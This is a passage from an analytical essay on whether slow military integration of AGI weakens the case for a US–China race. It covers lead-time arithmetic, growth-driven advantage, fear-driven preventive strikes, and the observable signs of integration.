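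Aschenbrenner would reject the scores. If winning alone were worth more than 10, a state would gain by racing even if it was sure its rival had stopped. He calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful" for roughly this reason. Slow integration weakens his argument somewhat, because it reduces what a state can gain by breaking an agreement and gives other states longer to react.

### Starting earlier

Someone who accepts that integration takes five years could conclude that a state should hurry even more, since each month of delay in building AGI postpones the benefit by a month. Ruzic similarly urges the United States to change how it buys and tests equipment before the next war forces it to.

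But his recommendations concern procurement, and a state can act on them without building AGI sooner. It can organise its data, connect its networks and train its officers with the AI it already has. The objection is stronger for work that cannot begin until the new system exists, such as testing it and learning when it fails.

If both sides completed three of the five years of integration work before AGI arrived, only two would remain, and a four-month lead would produce a gap of 17 percent instead of 7. Getting AGI first therefore matters more when both forces are better prepared, so early reforms that make sense for each country could strengthen the case for racing.

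### Growing richer first

Besides launching cyberattacks, a leader might get around its own military's bottlenecks by using AGI to grow richer first and buying a larger military later.

Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year once AI and robots do most of the work. Suppose AGI raises growth from 3 to 30 percent a year, and two economies of equal size get it four months apart. When the second begins to grow faster, the first is about 8 percent larger, and it stays 8 percent larger for as long as both grow at the same rate. With a three-year lead, it would be twice as large. Unlike the military gap in the earlier model, this gap does not close when the rival finishes integrating.

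An 8 percent advantage is far from decisive, and civilian firms face integration bottlenecks too, so the economic route is most persuasive if the lead lasts for years. Slow adoption of AI across the rival's economy could make it last that long, even if the rival's laboratories are only months behind.

### Acting on fear

Leaders act on what they believe a weapon can do, and they may be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when China either had no bomb or had only just tested its first. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had earlier proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. A Chinese or American leader might likewise attack a data centre without waiting to find out how quickly the other side's navy could use the AI developed there.

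In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on whether leaders believe a disarming strike is possible, even if it is technically a fantasy. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought its deterrent was about to fail. Weisiger agrees that military AI could destabilise politics if leaders believed exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. A race can therefore remain just as likely even if slow integration makes it unnecessary.

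Slow integration might increase states' fear of one another. Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage replies that haste makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right about uncertainty, slow integration could prolong the danger past the arrival of AGI, because a rival would know that the system existed but not how much of the military could use it.

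On the other hand, rivals can observe some signs of integration. Wang and colleagues suggest watching the PLA's exercises, its contracts with outside suppliers, and any transfers of personnel to civilian projects where they could learn to work with AI. Chinese analysts could look for similar signs in the United States, where far more of this information is public. If they found that American units were still struggling to use last year's models, they would have less reason to fear a sudden attack.
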